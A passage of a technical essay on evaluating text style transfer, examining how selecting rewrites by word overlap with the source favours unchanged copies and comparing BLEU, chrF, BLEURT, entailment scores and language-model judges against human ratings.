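A short Yelp sentence shows how this can favour a failure. The task is to make "these two women are professionals." negative. The human writer added one word: "these two women are not professionals." *Style Transformer*'s system produced "these two women are amateur.", which is ungrammatical but does reverse the judgement. Against the human reference, that rewrite scores 45.5 and an unchanged copy of the source scores 51.2. The copy scores higher because it contains "professionals", which the reference keeps and negates.

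Suzgun and colleagues noticed that adding "not" is sometimes enough to turn a positive review negative, and suggest this as one possible reason their models did better in that direction. It also means the word that determines a review's sentiment can have very little effect on its BLEU score.

### What a copy scores on Yelp

*The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) tests the simplest baseline, which returns every source sentence unchanged. On the 1,000 Yelp test sentences that have human references, these copies had a reference-BLEU of 31.4 and an accuracy of 2.4%. The highest BLEU among the trained systems in the comparison was 22.5, at an accuracy of 84.3%. It came from a system Pang had built with a colleague, which had a BLEU of 16.3 and an accuracy of 89.7% when he stopped its training at a different point.

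Pang concluded that either no earlier system had improved on copying or BLEU alone is not a good measure of style transfer. The accuracy figure shows that the second is correct, because a method that leaves nearly every verdict unchanged hasn't attempted the task. He still thought BLEU might be useful for measuring how much content survives.

*Style Transformer* has a similar copy baseline, with an accuracy of 3.8%, a reference-BLEU of 23 and, by definition, a source-BLEU of 100. The best system's reference-BLEU was 20.3, so the copy beat every system, as it did in Pang's paper. Pang's copy scored higher, at 31.4, probably because of the scoring software. Both papers used the same human references, but Pang used the multi-bleu script and *Style Transformer* used the NLTK library.

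The paper also shows that copying can arise in training, where there are no candidates to choose from. Its system is trained on three objectives: reproduce a sentence when it already has the requested style, recover the original from a rewrite, and produce output that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as the requested style. When the researchers removed the discriminator, accuracy fell to 3.3% and BLEU rose to 22.9, almost exactly the scores of the copy baseline. Both remaining objectives reward keeping the source, and copying is the easiest way to meet them. Selection by source-BLEU also fails to reward a change of style, although the model has at least been prompted to make one before selection begins.

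Sudhakar and colleagues proposed replacing BLEU with GLEU, a metric from grammar correction that compares an output with both the source and the reference. It rewards correct changes and penalises words that the output kept but the reference changed. On Yelp, their best system scored 11.6 and the unchanged copy 7.6. They wrote that GLEU avoids the weaknesses of the other automatic metrics, but their Amazon results contradict this, with the copy scoring 19.3 and the best of seven systems 14.9. The copy won there, even though GLEU penalises missing edits, because the human writers had changed so little in the product reviews.

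In the caption task, unchanged copies had an accuracy of exactly 50.0% because the classifier must label each plain factual caption as either romantic or humorous, so a copy counts as a success for one target and a failure for the other. On Amazon, copies had an accuracy of 20.4% and human rewrites 42.6%, a much smaller gap than on Yelp, where the figures were 2.6% and 75.2%. An evaluation on Amazon would therefore understate the harm from returning copies.

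### Medical, Shakespearean, formal and non-toxic text

Researchers have measured the selection rule mainly on sentiment, so any comparison with other styles is indirect. Copy baselines give some idea of what the rule would do. *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) reports them for four tasks: rewriting lay medical text as an expert would, turning modern English into Shakespeare's, making informal text formal, and detoxifying text.

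Their method needs only examples of the target style. A translation program turns each example into German or Chinese and back, which removes much of the style. A language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) then learns to restore it. New input normally goes through the same translation first. The table compares an unchanged copy with the same Llama model given five examples and no training, and with the version of their trained system that had the highest BLEU on every task. Each cell gives style accuracy, then reference-BLEU.

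| Target style | Unchanged copy | Prompted Llama | Trained system, highest BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert medical | 10.7%, 14.01 | 39.6%, 9.58 | 67.1%, 14.55 |
| Shakespearean | 0.9%, 15.35 | 77.1%, 12.79 | 73.1%, 18.69 |
| Formal | 14.9%, 16.54 | 52.1%, 19.34 | 55.6%, 26.62 |
| Non-toxic | 1.2%, 20.03 | 79.2%, 21.35 | 90.2%, 20.21 |

Formality is the only task where every system in the paper beat the unchanged copy on BLEU. For Shakespearean English, only one of the six variants of the paper's method beat the copy in the main comparison, and that variant also received a list of preferred terms and names. In the same comparison, no system beat the copy on medical text, and only the prompted model beat it on detoxification.

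The version in the last column beat the copy on all four tasks because it received the original sentence instead of one that had been translated into another language and back, so it kept more of the source's words. On every task, its BLEU was higher than with translated input and its accuracy was lower, by between 1 and 11 points. Selecting candidates by word overlap also raises BLEU and lowers accuracy.

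Liu and Koehn say that systems fall below the copy on medical text and detoxification because source and reference already overlap heavily. This is plausible for detoxification, where the copy has the highest BLEU of the four, but not for medical text, where it has the lowest. A more likely explanation for medical text is that the expert's new wording is hard to predict. A system loses matching words whenever it changes the source, and it gains new matches only if it guesses the words the reference uses. On formality, systems seem to guess well enough to beat the copy. The detoxification comparison is fragile because the test set has only 150 sentences and the scores are within about 1.5 points of each other.

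If selection replaced half of the prompted model's outputs with copies, these figures suggest that style accuracy would fall by roughly 39 points on detoxification, 38 on Shakespearean English, 19 on formality and 14 on medical text. The losses are smaller on the last two tasks because the prompted model's accuracy was lower to begin with and the classifiers already accepted more than a tenth of the unchanged sources, so they don't show that copying is less of a problem there.

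The effect on reference-BLEU would vary by task in both size and direction. Returning more exact copies would raise BLEU on medical and Shakespearean text, where copies score higher than the prompted model, but lower it on formality and detoxification, where they score lower. The increase that Reif and colleagues found on Yelp might therefore not appear on every task, although small successful edits could still raise BLEU where copies don't.

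### Where a close rewrite can also be a good one

The damage also depends on how close a successful rewrite can stay to the source. One formality pair in Suzgun and colleagues starts from "and so what if it is a rebound relationship for both of you?" The formal version only drops "and so", and its source-BLEU is 84.6. In an example from their Shakespeare data, where the task is to modernise the language, "so soon forsaken" becomes "given up so quickly". The modern sentence shares no run of four tokens with the original, so its source-BLEU is zero. If the pool contained no copy, the overlap rule could pick the formal rewrite over looser ones. But it would choose almost any candidate that kept a few of the old phrases over the modernised sentence.

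Comparisons between models also suggest that overlap with the source is less of a warning sign on formality than on the Shakespeare task. On Shakespeare, GPT-J was twice as accurate as GPT-2-XL (78% against 39%) but had a lower source-BLEU (31.8 against 38.4). On formality, GPT-Neo had both a higher accuracy than GPT-2-XL (85% against 82%) and a higher source-BLEU (49.6 against 41.9). Two pairs of models are thin evidence, and differences in ability could account for both results.

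Pang considers the Yelp sentiment task highly idealised because changing a single word can often reverse the sentiment, so successful rewrites can be very close to the source. But returning the source unchanged is a worse failure for sentiment than for formality, because a copied complaint says the opposite of the praise that was requested, while a copied informal sentence still conveys what the writer meant.

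Choosing the output closest to the source is a useful safeguard when the main risk is that a model will change the subject, as Pang's main example shows. He imagines training a system on Dickens and on modern novels, then asking it to modernise "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success." A good rewrite would be "Oliver thought the gathering was successful." A system that has learned only which words are typical of each collection might produce "Karl enjoyed the party in LA", because names and places differ between the two collections as much as style does. A style classifier could prefer the version about Karl, but word overlap favours the one about Oliver because it keeps his name and the gathering. An unchanged copy of the Dickens sentence would still have more overlap than either.

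### Grammar correction and over-editing

Grammar correction is the most favourable task for an overlap rule, because the ideal output is often nearly identical to the source. Suzgun and colleagues tested grammar correction on JFLEG, a collection of sentences from student essays. Returning each sentence unchanged scored 37.2 on GLEU, and most of their models did worse. GPT-2-XL changed very little (its source-BLEU was 91.5) but still made the text slightly worse on balance, scoring 35.9. GPT-J changed far more (its source-BLEU was 59.1) and was the only model to beat the unchanged copies, scoring 40.0.

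Reference-BLEU ranks these two models in the opposite order, with 74.8 for GPT-2-XL and 64.8 for GPT-J. Even on a task that calls for small edits, the output with more shared words was less useful. Those models are now old, and copying is no longer hard to beat. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) reports 62.6 GLEU on JFLEG for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, although differences in text cleaning may affect the comparison.

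Newer models tend to have the opposite fault. They correct the errors and then go on to replace words and rephrase passages that were already fine. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Fluency correction allows such changes, while minimal-edit correction, which suits language learners, allows only the repair of clear mistakes. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the standard tests for the minimal kind treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. They do this with a score that combines precision $P$, the share of the system's edits that are right, and recall $R$, the share of needed edits that it made:

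$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

$F_{0.5}$ gives precision more weight than recall, but an unchanged copy still scores zero because it makes none of the needed edits and so has zero recall. In this respect, $F_{0.5}$ is safer than BLEU or GLEU as a measure of closeness.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested six commercial models and one open model. When simply asked to fix all errors, every model had high recall and poor precision. Stricter instructions helped, as did giving a model many sentences at once. On a test set of learners' writing, listing the permitted types of correction in the prompt and batching fifteen sentences at a time raised Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision from 53.3 to 74.1. Refining the prompt further brought the model's $F_{0.5}$ to 78.32, just short of the 78.70 of the best model trained for the task.

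When Karpo and Chernodub increased the batch from 1 sentence to 120, the share of sentences left unchanged rose from 33.8% to 50.5% for Gemini and from 43.8% to 80.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Precision rose with batch size, but recall dropped and a separate fluency score fell almost steadily. The researchers suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, but they did not test this.

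An overlap rule would also limit over-editing, since it picks the candidate with the fewest changes. Neither of these two 2026 papers tried it. The copy formula would overstate the harm, because the sentences a model leaves alone are often already correct. The rule is risky for errors that the model usually fixes but occasionally misses. If the model left such a sentence unchanged one time in twenty, choosing the closest of sixteen candidates would leave the error in place more than half the time.

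Goto and colleagues found another limit to choosing whole candidates. They sampled eight corrections of each sentence, then either picked the candidate that agreed best with the other seven or split all eight into separate edits and applied only those that appeared in enough of them. On CWEB-G, a collection of texts with few errors, Llama 3.1 had an $F_{0.5}$ of 22.9 with neither method, 22.8 when picking a whole candidate and 36.9 when voting on edits. If every candidate contains some unnecessary change, the chosen one will too, even if it is the closest to the source.

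The benefit of voting also depended on how much editing the text needed. On CWEB-G, the best setting accepted an edit only if all eight samples contained it. On JFLEG, where the references also improve fluency, the best threshold for the models without special training was between one and three samples. Voting lowered $F_{0.5}$ there for two of the three models. A fixed preference for fewer changes would probably have the same problem across style tasks, allowing too many edits on one task and too few on another.

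Evidence on over-editing in detoxification is weaker. *Text Detoxification* (2025) states that earlier methods often fail to balance removing toxicity against keeping the meaning, but it gives an example rather than a rate. Liu and Koehn's results offer indirect evidence. In their main comparison, the classifier accepted 82% to 94% of the outputs from each of their method's six variants as non-toxic, yet these outputs shared fewer words with the human references than the toxic originals did. Changing only the offensive words should have produced at least about as much overlap as the originals had, so the variants probably rewrote more than they needed to.

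Selection by overlap could reduce this kind of fault, because a good detoxified sentence may differ from its source by only one word. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) uses two baselines that score very close together on any measure of overlap. One deletes the words on a list of obscenities. The other, called Duplicate, returns the toxic sentence unchanged and gets a perfect similarity score by definition.

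## What word overlap says about preserved meaning

Source-BLEU has two faults as a measure of fidelity. It ignores style, so it penalizes changes the user asked for. It also measures meaning poorly, which would be a problem even if nobody wanted a new style. People usually defend the overlap rule by saying it trades some style accuracy for a more faithful rewrite. But if shared wording is a poor guide to shared meaning, users may lose style accuracy and gain little fidelity.

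Word overlap is a faulty measure of meaning even in plain paraphrasing. The table gives source-BLEU without smoothing for four versions of the source "the bank has told us that our loan application was approved", none of which is meant to change its style.

| Version | Effect on the meaning | Source-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "yesterday" added at the end | Adds an invented detail | 90.4 |
| "approved" becomes "rejected" | Reverses it | 89.3 |
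| "loan" removed | Hardly changes it | 71.1 |
| "we heard from the bank that they will lend us the money" | Keeps it | 0 |

Of these four candidates, the overlap rule would choose the one with the invented date, or the one with the rejected loan if the first were removed. As in the Yelp reviews, the word that decides the outcome has little effect on the score. The paraphrase scores zero because the longest run of words it shares with the source is "the bank". Smoothing would raise its score only to about 8.

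Constructed examples can't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers ask people to rate how well real rewrites keep the meaning, then calculate the correlation between those ratings and a measure's scores. A correlation of 1 means the two agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the measure tends to give higher scores to the rewrites people rate lower.

### Ratings with the style words hidden

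Mir and colleagues tried to remove style from the comparison before measuring meaning. They trained a simple classifier on Yelp reviews and treated the words that most influenced its decisions, such as "horrible" and "refreshing", as style words. They replaced these words with a placeholder in both the source and the output. After masking, "the girls up front incompetent" and "the girls up front are amazing" differ only in the word "are".

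Three raters scored 244 outputs from each of three older systems from 1 to 5. Masking raised the raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when raters always agree), from 0.173 to 0.297. Agreement was still low, and noisy ratings limit how well any automatic measure can match them.

On the masked sentences, BLEU had an average correlation of 0.429 with the ratings. METEOR, which also credits synonyms and shared word stems, reached 0.448. Word Mover's Distance, which represents words as points in a space where related words lie close together and measures how far the words of one sentence must move to match those of the other, reached 0.483. Its advantage over BLEU is about as large as the margin of error on each figure, so these results show only a modest benefit from recognising related words.

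Mir and colleagues gave no correlations for unmasked sentences, so their results don't show how much masking helped the automatic measures. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* compares masked and unmasked sentences on newer outputs. Masking lowered BLEU's correlation with human ratings on sentiment transfer in all three languages tested: from 0.24 to 0.21 in English, from 0.24 to 0.15 in Hindi and from 0.32 to 0.23 in Bengali. It made almost no difference on detoxification. These figures don't support the paper's discussion, which describes masking as a slight improvement. One possible reason for the drop is that an automatic list of style words also catches some content words, and masking those hides real changes of meaning.

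### Comparing with the source or with a reference

Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, compared measures for formality transfer in four languages. They used existing human ratings, from 1 to 6, of how close each formal output was in meaning to its informal source. The outputs came from five systems per language, ranging from simple baselines to neural networks. The table gives each measure's correlation with the ratings. BERTScore matches words by their similarity in context, as computed by a neural network, and chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words.

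| Measure | English | Italian | Brazilian Portuguese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-BLEU | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Source-BLEU | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Source-BLEU does fairly well here, and chrF, another overlap measure, matches or beats the neural measure in every language. Briakou and colleagues suggest that chrF benefits from recognising misspelt words, which are common in informal text. If a system corrects "definately" to "definitely", BLEU finds no match between the two words, while chrF still matches most of the letters. Source-BLEU's problems therefore come partly from requiring exact word matches, which chrF does not.

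Reference-BLEU did worst in all four languages, yet 75% of the automatic evaluations of meaning that Briakou and colleagues found in the formality literature used it. It did better at comparing whole systems. Reference-BLEU agreed with human rankings of overall quality on 30 of 40 pairs of systems, compared with 22 for chrF. Averaging over many sentences reduces the effect of how one person happened to phrase each reference.

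Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, found the same split between systems and sentences. They took 80 English sentences, half to be made formal and half informal, and collected rewrites from eight published systems. Two proficient English speakers scored each of the 640 outputs from 0 to 100 for preserved content. Their scores correlated at 0.86, so they are much less noisy than the ratings for the Yelp outputs.

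Two of the systems had almost the same source-BLEU, 60.8 and 61.0, but raters put the first 0.54 standard deviations above the average for preserved content and the second 0.66 below it. BLEURT, a neural measure trained on human judgements, scored their outputs 0.85 and 0.19 against the source. Across all eight systems, the correlation with the human ratings, calculated from the published averages, is 0.44 for source-BLEU, 0.94 for reference-BLEU and 0.99 for BLEURT against the source. Eight systems is a small sample, but the difference between 0.44 and the other two figures is large.

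For single sentences, every measure agreed better with the raters when it compared the output with the source than with a single reference. This supports the overlap rule's use of the source, because the rule ranks single sentences. But agreement weakened when Lai and colleagues restricted the comparison to the best systems. A measure can easily separate a good rewrite from a garbled one, but has more trouble separating two good ones. Choosing among sixteen samples from one capable model mostly means separating good rewrites.

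The human-written rewrites had a source-BLEU of only 29.1, while the lowest-scoring of the eight systems had 47.2. Raters still scored the human versions close to the average for preserved content, behind five of the systems. The writers may have changed the meaning somewhat. Raters may also treat familiar wording as a sign that the meaning is preserved, in which case correlations with their ratings overstate how well every overlap measure captures preserved meaning.

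### Entailment in both directions

A more direct test of whether two sentences mean the same thing is whether each entails the other. One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. "Our loan was approved yesterday" entails "our loan was approved", but not the reverse, because the second sentence gives no date.

If the source doesn't entail the rewrite, the rewrite has added something, and if the rewrite doesn't entail the source, it has left something out. Changing "approved" to "rejected" fails in both directions, while a full paraphrase passes in both, whatever words it uses. Neural networks trained on many sentence pairs labelled by people can estimate whether one sentence entails another.

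Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022) built the Mutual Implication Score on this idea in *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer*. They feed a pair of sentences to an entailment network in both orders, join the two internal representations, and pass them to a small classifier that produces one score. They trained the classifier on pairs of questions from Quora, labelled by whether the two mean the same thing.

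They then compared 57 measures with human ratings on 19 datasets, ten of style transfer and nine of ordinary paraphrases. On the style-transfer datasets, the Mutual Implication Score had an average correlation of 0.54 with the ratings. Measures based on words or characters averaged 0.35, and the best of them reached 0.41. Several other neural measures did about as well as the new score, so its advantage over BLEU comes at least partly from using a trained network at all. Averaging the two entailment probabilities from existing networks, without the extra training, gave correlations between 0.43 and 0.47.

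The score was weakest on sentiment, at 0.28. This is expected because a successful sentiment rewrite contradicts its source, so it fails the entailment test in both directions. The test can be good at detecting changes in meaning, but it doesn't distinguish changes the user requested from unwanted ones.

Babakov and colleagues also used six of the datasets to rank whole systems by preserved content. Rankings from the Mutual Implication Score correlated with the human rankings at 0.93 on average, compared with 0.92 for BLEURT, 0.10 for BLEU and 0.03 for chrF. BLEURT identified the best system in five of the six datasets, and BLEU did so in one.

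The figure for chrF is hard to reconcile with its first place in the study by Briakou and colleagues, although the results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns single formality outputs and the other concerns whole systems on several tasks. The survey by Ostheimer and colleagues found similar disagreements over source-BLEU, which had a high correlation with human ratings of content in one validation study and a low one in another. The survey's count of 15 validated content metrics out of 35 is also generous, because it rests on the assumption that a check on one style task holds for all the others. Of the 89 papers, 33 used at least one metric that nobody had validated on any task.

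### A test with errors in the closest rewrites

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, offer an explanation for BLEU's respectable results in some studies. Researchers usually test measures on whatever outputs their systems produced. Pauli et al. suggest that in such data the successful outputs tend to be close to the source and the bad ones far from it, so overlap agrees with human ratings without detecting any errors of meaning.

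A test set of 500 rewrites was designed to break the link between word overlap and preserved meaning. Each source has two rewrites. One changes the style a great deal but keeps the content. The other changes the style less and stays closer to the original wording, but contains a deliberate error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faithful rewrite in a positive style has the two "Great Presidents" strengthening ties over lunch. The faulty one is "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady."

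The researchers wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand, to change sentiment or remove toxic language. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the other 400, which make text catchier, politer, more persuasive or more formal. Three people rated each rewrite for content and style. They agreed well on content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.768, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The table shows how well each measure correlates with human ratings of content on three kinds of data: outputs from existing systems, rewrites people wrote for earlier datasets, and the new test set. All the measures compare a rewrite with its source. The language-model judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, received the source, the requested style and the rewrite, and returned a score from 1 to 5.

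| Measure | System outputs | Human-written rewrites | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood measure (8 billion parameters) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Language-model judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The judge did slightly worse than BERTScore and only a little better than BLEU on system outputs, but much better than both on the new test set. BLEU's correlation there was −0.82 for sentiment, −0.45 for detoxification, and close to zero or slightly negative for the other four tasks. The correlation for embedding similarity, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists, fell from 0.62 on system outputs to 0.01, so replacing words with embeddings does not by itself solve the problem.

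The negative figures partly reflect the study's design. The researchers put the errors in the versions closest to the source, so any measure of closeness was bound to do badly. The results therefore don't show that source-BLEU usually gives the less faithful rewrite a higher score, only that it can't detect an error in a sentence that is otherwise close to the source, which is the kind of sentence the overlap rule favours.

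The likelihood measure in the table is the paper's own proposal. A language model reads the source together with one of three instructions: rewrite the sentence in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token of the output, the model calculates how probable that token would be under each instruction, given the tokens before it. The measure takes the highest of the three probabilities and averages their logarithms over the $n$ tokens:

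$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\,p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\,p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right).$$

A token lowers the score only if it is improbable under all three instructions. Suppose someone asks for a more formal version of the sentence about the loan, and every word the output keeps has a probability of 0.95 under the instruction to repeat. An unchanged copy would score −0.05. If "informed" replaces "told", it might have a probability of 0.3 under the style instruction, and the sentence would score about −0.16. If "rejected" replaces "approved", its probability might be 0.002 even under the most favourable instruction, and the score would be −0.61. BLEU, however, penalizes "informed" more than "rejected", because "told" is further from the end of the sentence.

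The method needs no training examples and works with a fairly small model, but its correlation on the sentiment part of the test set was only 0.09. It also gives unchanged copies high scores by design, since repeating a sentence preserves its content. Selecting candidates by this measure alone would still return copies when the pool contained them.

### Newer outputs and language-model judges

Language model ratings of content preservation have not always matched human ratings more closely than word-overlap scores have. In *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) tested several models on the 732 outputs that Mir and colleagues had collected. The best model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, had a correlation of 0.404 with the human content ratings, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 0.271. Among the overlap metrics, METEOR had a correlation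 of 0.420 and BLEU 0.339.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* used outputs from GPT-3.5, two open 7-billion-parameter models and some older specialised systems. The table gives the correlation between human ratings of content and each measure's comparison of the output with the source. Translation Edit Rate (TER) counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

| Measure | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
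|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| BLEURT | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

BLEU has the lowest figure in every column. Its correlations in English are also well below the 0.57 that Pauli and colleagues found on older outputs. This fits their explanation, because newer models produce fewer garbled sentences for an overlap measure to detect, but the tasks and raters also differ. GPT-4 has the highest figure in only one column, but it led these five measures in four of the five columns when the same study correlated ranks instead of raw scores. Which measure looks best therefore depends partly on the choice of statistic.

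Similarity measures have had their best recent result in detoxification. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) used 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages, and native speakers judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning. Of the automatic measures, embedding similarity between the toxic source and the rewrite agreed best with the raters in five of the languages. A version that also used a human reference beat six language-model judges in six languages. Even chrF was competitive in Arabic, German and Ukrainian, which the researchers attribute to rewrites that replace only a few words.

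They were surprised that similarity to the source did so well, and suspected that raters might favour rewrites that mirror the original and mark down equally faithful paraphrases. If so, the human ratings share some of the bias that researchers use them to detect. The judges in the study were also fairly small or cheap models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

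Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, question whether correlation with human ratings is a good test of a metric. Correlation is sensitive to tied ratings and to ratings bunched at one end of the scale, and the same value means different things depending on how closely human raters agree. They instead train a simple model to predict the human rating from a metric's score. They then judge the model's accuracy on new examples, using a constant guess as the lower reference point and the level of agreement between people as the upper one.

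One study evaluated 32 metrics in ten languages on a task in which a model rewrites a text in the style of a sample. Language-model judges correlated much more strongly with the raters than the other metrics did. After calibration, simple string and embedding measures could match the best judges on style. No metric did well across all the languages and qualities rated. Style and factual accuracy were rated separately, so the result for style doesn't support using source-BLEU to measure fidelity.

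In their data, selection also seems to have limited room to improve fidelity. Raters scored factual errors from 0 (best) to 4, and the average was 0.58 overall and 0.23 in English. When comparing two rewrites of the same text, raters distinguished them on style in 527 pairs but on factual accuracy in only 251. If most candidates from a current model are already accurate, choosing the one that shares the most words with the source will often make no difference to accuracy.

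None of these studies collected human ratings for a pool of samples from one model, which is what the overlap rule chooses from. Most of the correlations were calculated across different systems and source sentences, so a measure can score well by separating weak systems from strong ones or easy sentences from hard ones. Neither helps in choosing among sixteen rewrites of one sentence. The rule probably removed some digressions and invented details from LaMDA's pools in 2021, because those outputs contained plenty of both. The evidence that it improves fidelity is much weaker when a model produces mostly sound rewrites.

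### When keeping the wording is the goal

Overlap still has the practical advantage of speed. BLEU takes almost no computing time, while a language-model judge needs an extra model call for each candidate, or sixteen calls per source if there are sixteen candidates. Neural measures such as BLEURT fall in between. Most of those that Babakov and colleagues timed took less than a tenth of a second per sentence pair on a graphics card.

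With fixed settings, BLEU also always gives the same pair of sentences the same score, and anyone can see which words lowered it. A language-model judge's scores depend on how its instructions are worded. Ostheimer and colleagues tested eleven wordings for each quality, and calling the two sentences "A" and "B" instead of "S1" and "S2" was enough to make one model, Falcon, return mostly unusable answers. They averaged over several prompts to reduce this problem. Newer models follow instructions more reliably, but a company can still change or withdraw a commercial model, and then nobody can reproduce the scores.

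Overlap also affects judges. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) examines more than 94,000 judgements in which nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared machine summaries with human ones. Position bias, a preference for whichever text comes first or second, was stronger when the two summaries were more alike. Near-identical candidates are common in a pool of samples, so a small judge could choose among them largely by their order.

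Invented detail such as LaMDA's lowers the overlap score, but the size of the penalty depends on length, and "yesterday" lowers the score by fewer than ten points in the loan example. The rule therefore protects better against a model that embellishes than against one that gets a single fact wrong.

In some fields, meaning depends heavily on exact wording. *BenGER* (2026) tests language models on questions of German law. In a sample of 45 solutions, BLEU against a reference answer had a correlation of 0.70 with human reviewers' grades, compared with 0.32 for sentence embeddings. A correct legal answer probably has to use particular terms rather than near-synonyms. BLEU compared the solutions with a correct answer rather than an unrevised source, and the reviewers saw the same answer while grading, so some agreement was to be expected. Still, the result shows that measures of general similarity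 are not always better than word overlap.

The case for overlap is strongest when users want the wording itself kept. Someone who asks for a politer version of her own email may want to recognise it as hers. An editor who must approve every change has less to check when there are fewer changes. For these users, the weak correlation between overlap and ratings of meaning matters less.

Even then, BLEU is an awkward way to measure how little has changed. It can score a sentence with a few scattered replacements about as low as a full rewrite, while an edit count such as TER counts each replacement once. TER also agreed better than BLEU with human ratings of content in all five columns of the table above. But an edit count would still rank an unchanged copy first, and it would treat replacing "approved" with "rejected" as one small edit.

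## What happens as more candidates are compared on an imperfect score

Reif and colleagues compared single outputs with the closest of sixteen, so their results can't show what would happen with four candidates or a hundred. Theory can partly fill this gap, because best-of-n selection is common well beyond style transfer and researchers have worked out how far it moves a model's output and when a higher score starts to mean a worse text. Most of this work concerns reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, but much of the mathematics applies to any score.

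### Estimating the loss from a correlation

Take all the rewrites that a model might produce for one source. Each has an overlap score and a style strength, such as the classifier's confidence that it is in the target style. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that their correlation is $r$. After rescaling both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, style strength $V$ depends on overlap $U$ as follows:

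$$V = rU+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part of style strength that has nothing to do with overlap and averages zero. The overlap rule ranks candidates by $U$ alone, so $E$ still averages zero in the candidate it picks. The expected style strength of the selected output is therefore $r$ times the expected highest overlap among $n$ candidates:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{selected}}]=r\,m_n,\qquad m_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx.$$

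Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of $x$. The integral averages one candidate's score $x$ over the cases where the other $n-1$ all score lower, and the factor $n$ is there because any of the candidates could be the highest. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula for any rank in a sample. A table from the University of Washington lists values of $m_n$, including 0.564 for two candidates and 1.029 for four.

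If the correlation is −0.4, choosing the closest of sixteen candidates lowers average style strength by 0.4 × 1.77, or about 0.71 standard deviations. To convert this to accuracy, suppose a rewrite passes the classifier when its style strength is above some cut-off. Without selection, LaMDA's dialogue model with the augmented prompt had an accuracy of 90.6%, which puts the cut-off 1.32 standard deviations below the average. The last column of the table shows the share that would still pass after selection.

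| Candidates | $m_n$ | Change in style strength at r = −0.4 | Style accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.23 | 87% |
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.41 | 83% |
| 8 | 1.42 | −0.57 | 78% |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.71 | 74% |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.00 | 63% |

The measured accuracy with sixteen candidates was 73.7%. A correlation near −0.4 would account for this result, but nobody has measured the correlation, so the estimate remains unconfirmed. Working backwards from the other five LaMDA settings in the same way gives correlations between −0.18 and −0.54.

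In this estimate, accuracy falls by about four points each time the number of candidates doubles, so going from one candidate to two lowers it about as much as going from eight to sixteen. But overlap also rises in proportion to $m_n$, so style strength falls by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra overlap, whatever the number of candidates. Using four candidates instead of sixteen would shrink the gain in overlap and the loss of style strength by the same proportion.

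The formula also works for fidelity. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of content was 0.24 for English sentiment transfer and 0.14 for English detoxification. If those figures held within a single pool, choosing the closest of sixteen candidates would improve fidelity by 0.42 standard deviations for sentiment transfer and 0.25 for detoxification. On the test set that Pauli and colleagues built with errors in the closest rewrites, the correlation was −0.17, and the same calculation gives a loss of 0.30 standard deviations. These are rough estimates.

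### Where the bell curve fails

The estimate assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, but BLEU cannot exceed 100. An unchanged copy of the source always scores 100, so a few copies in the pool can make the estimate badly wrong.

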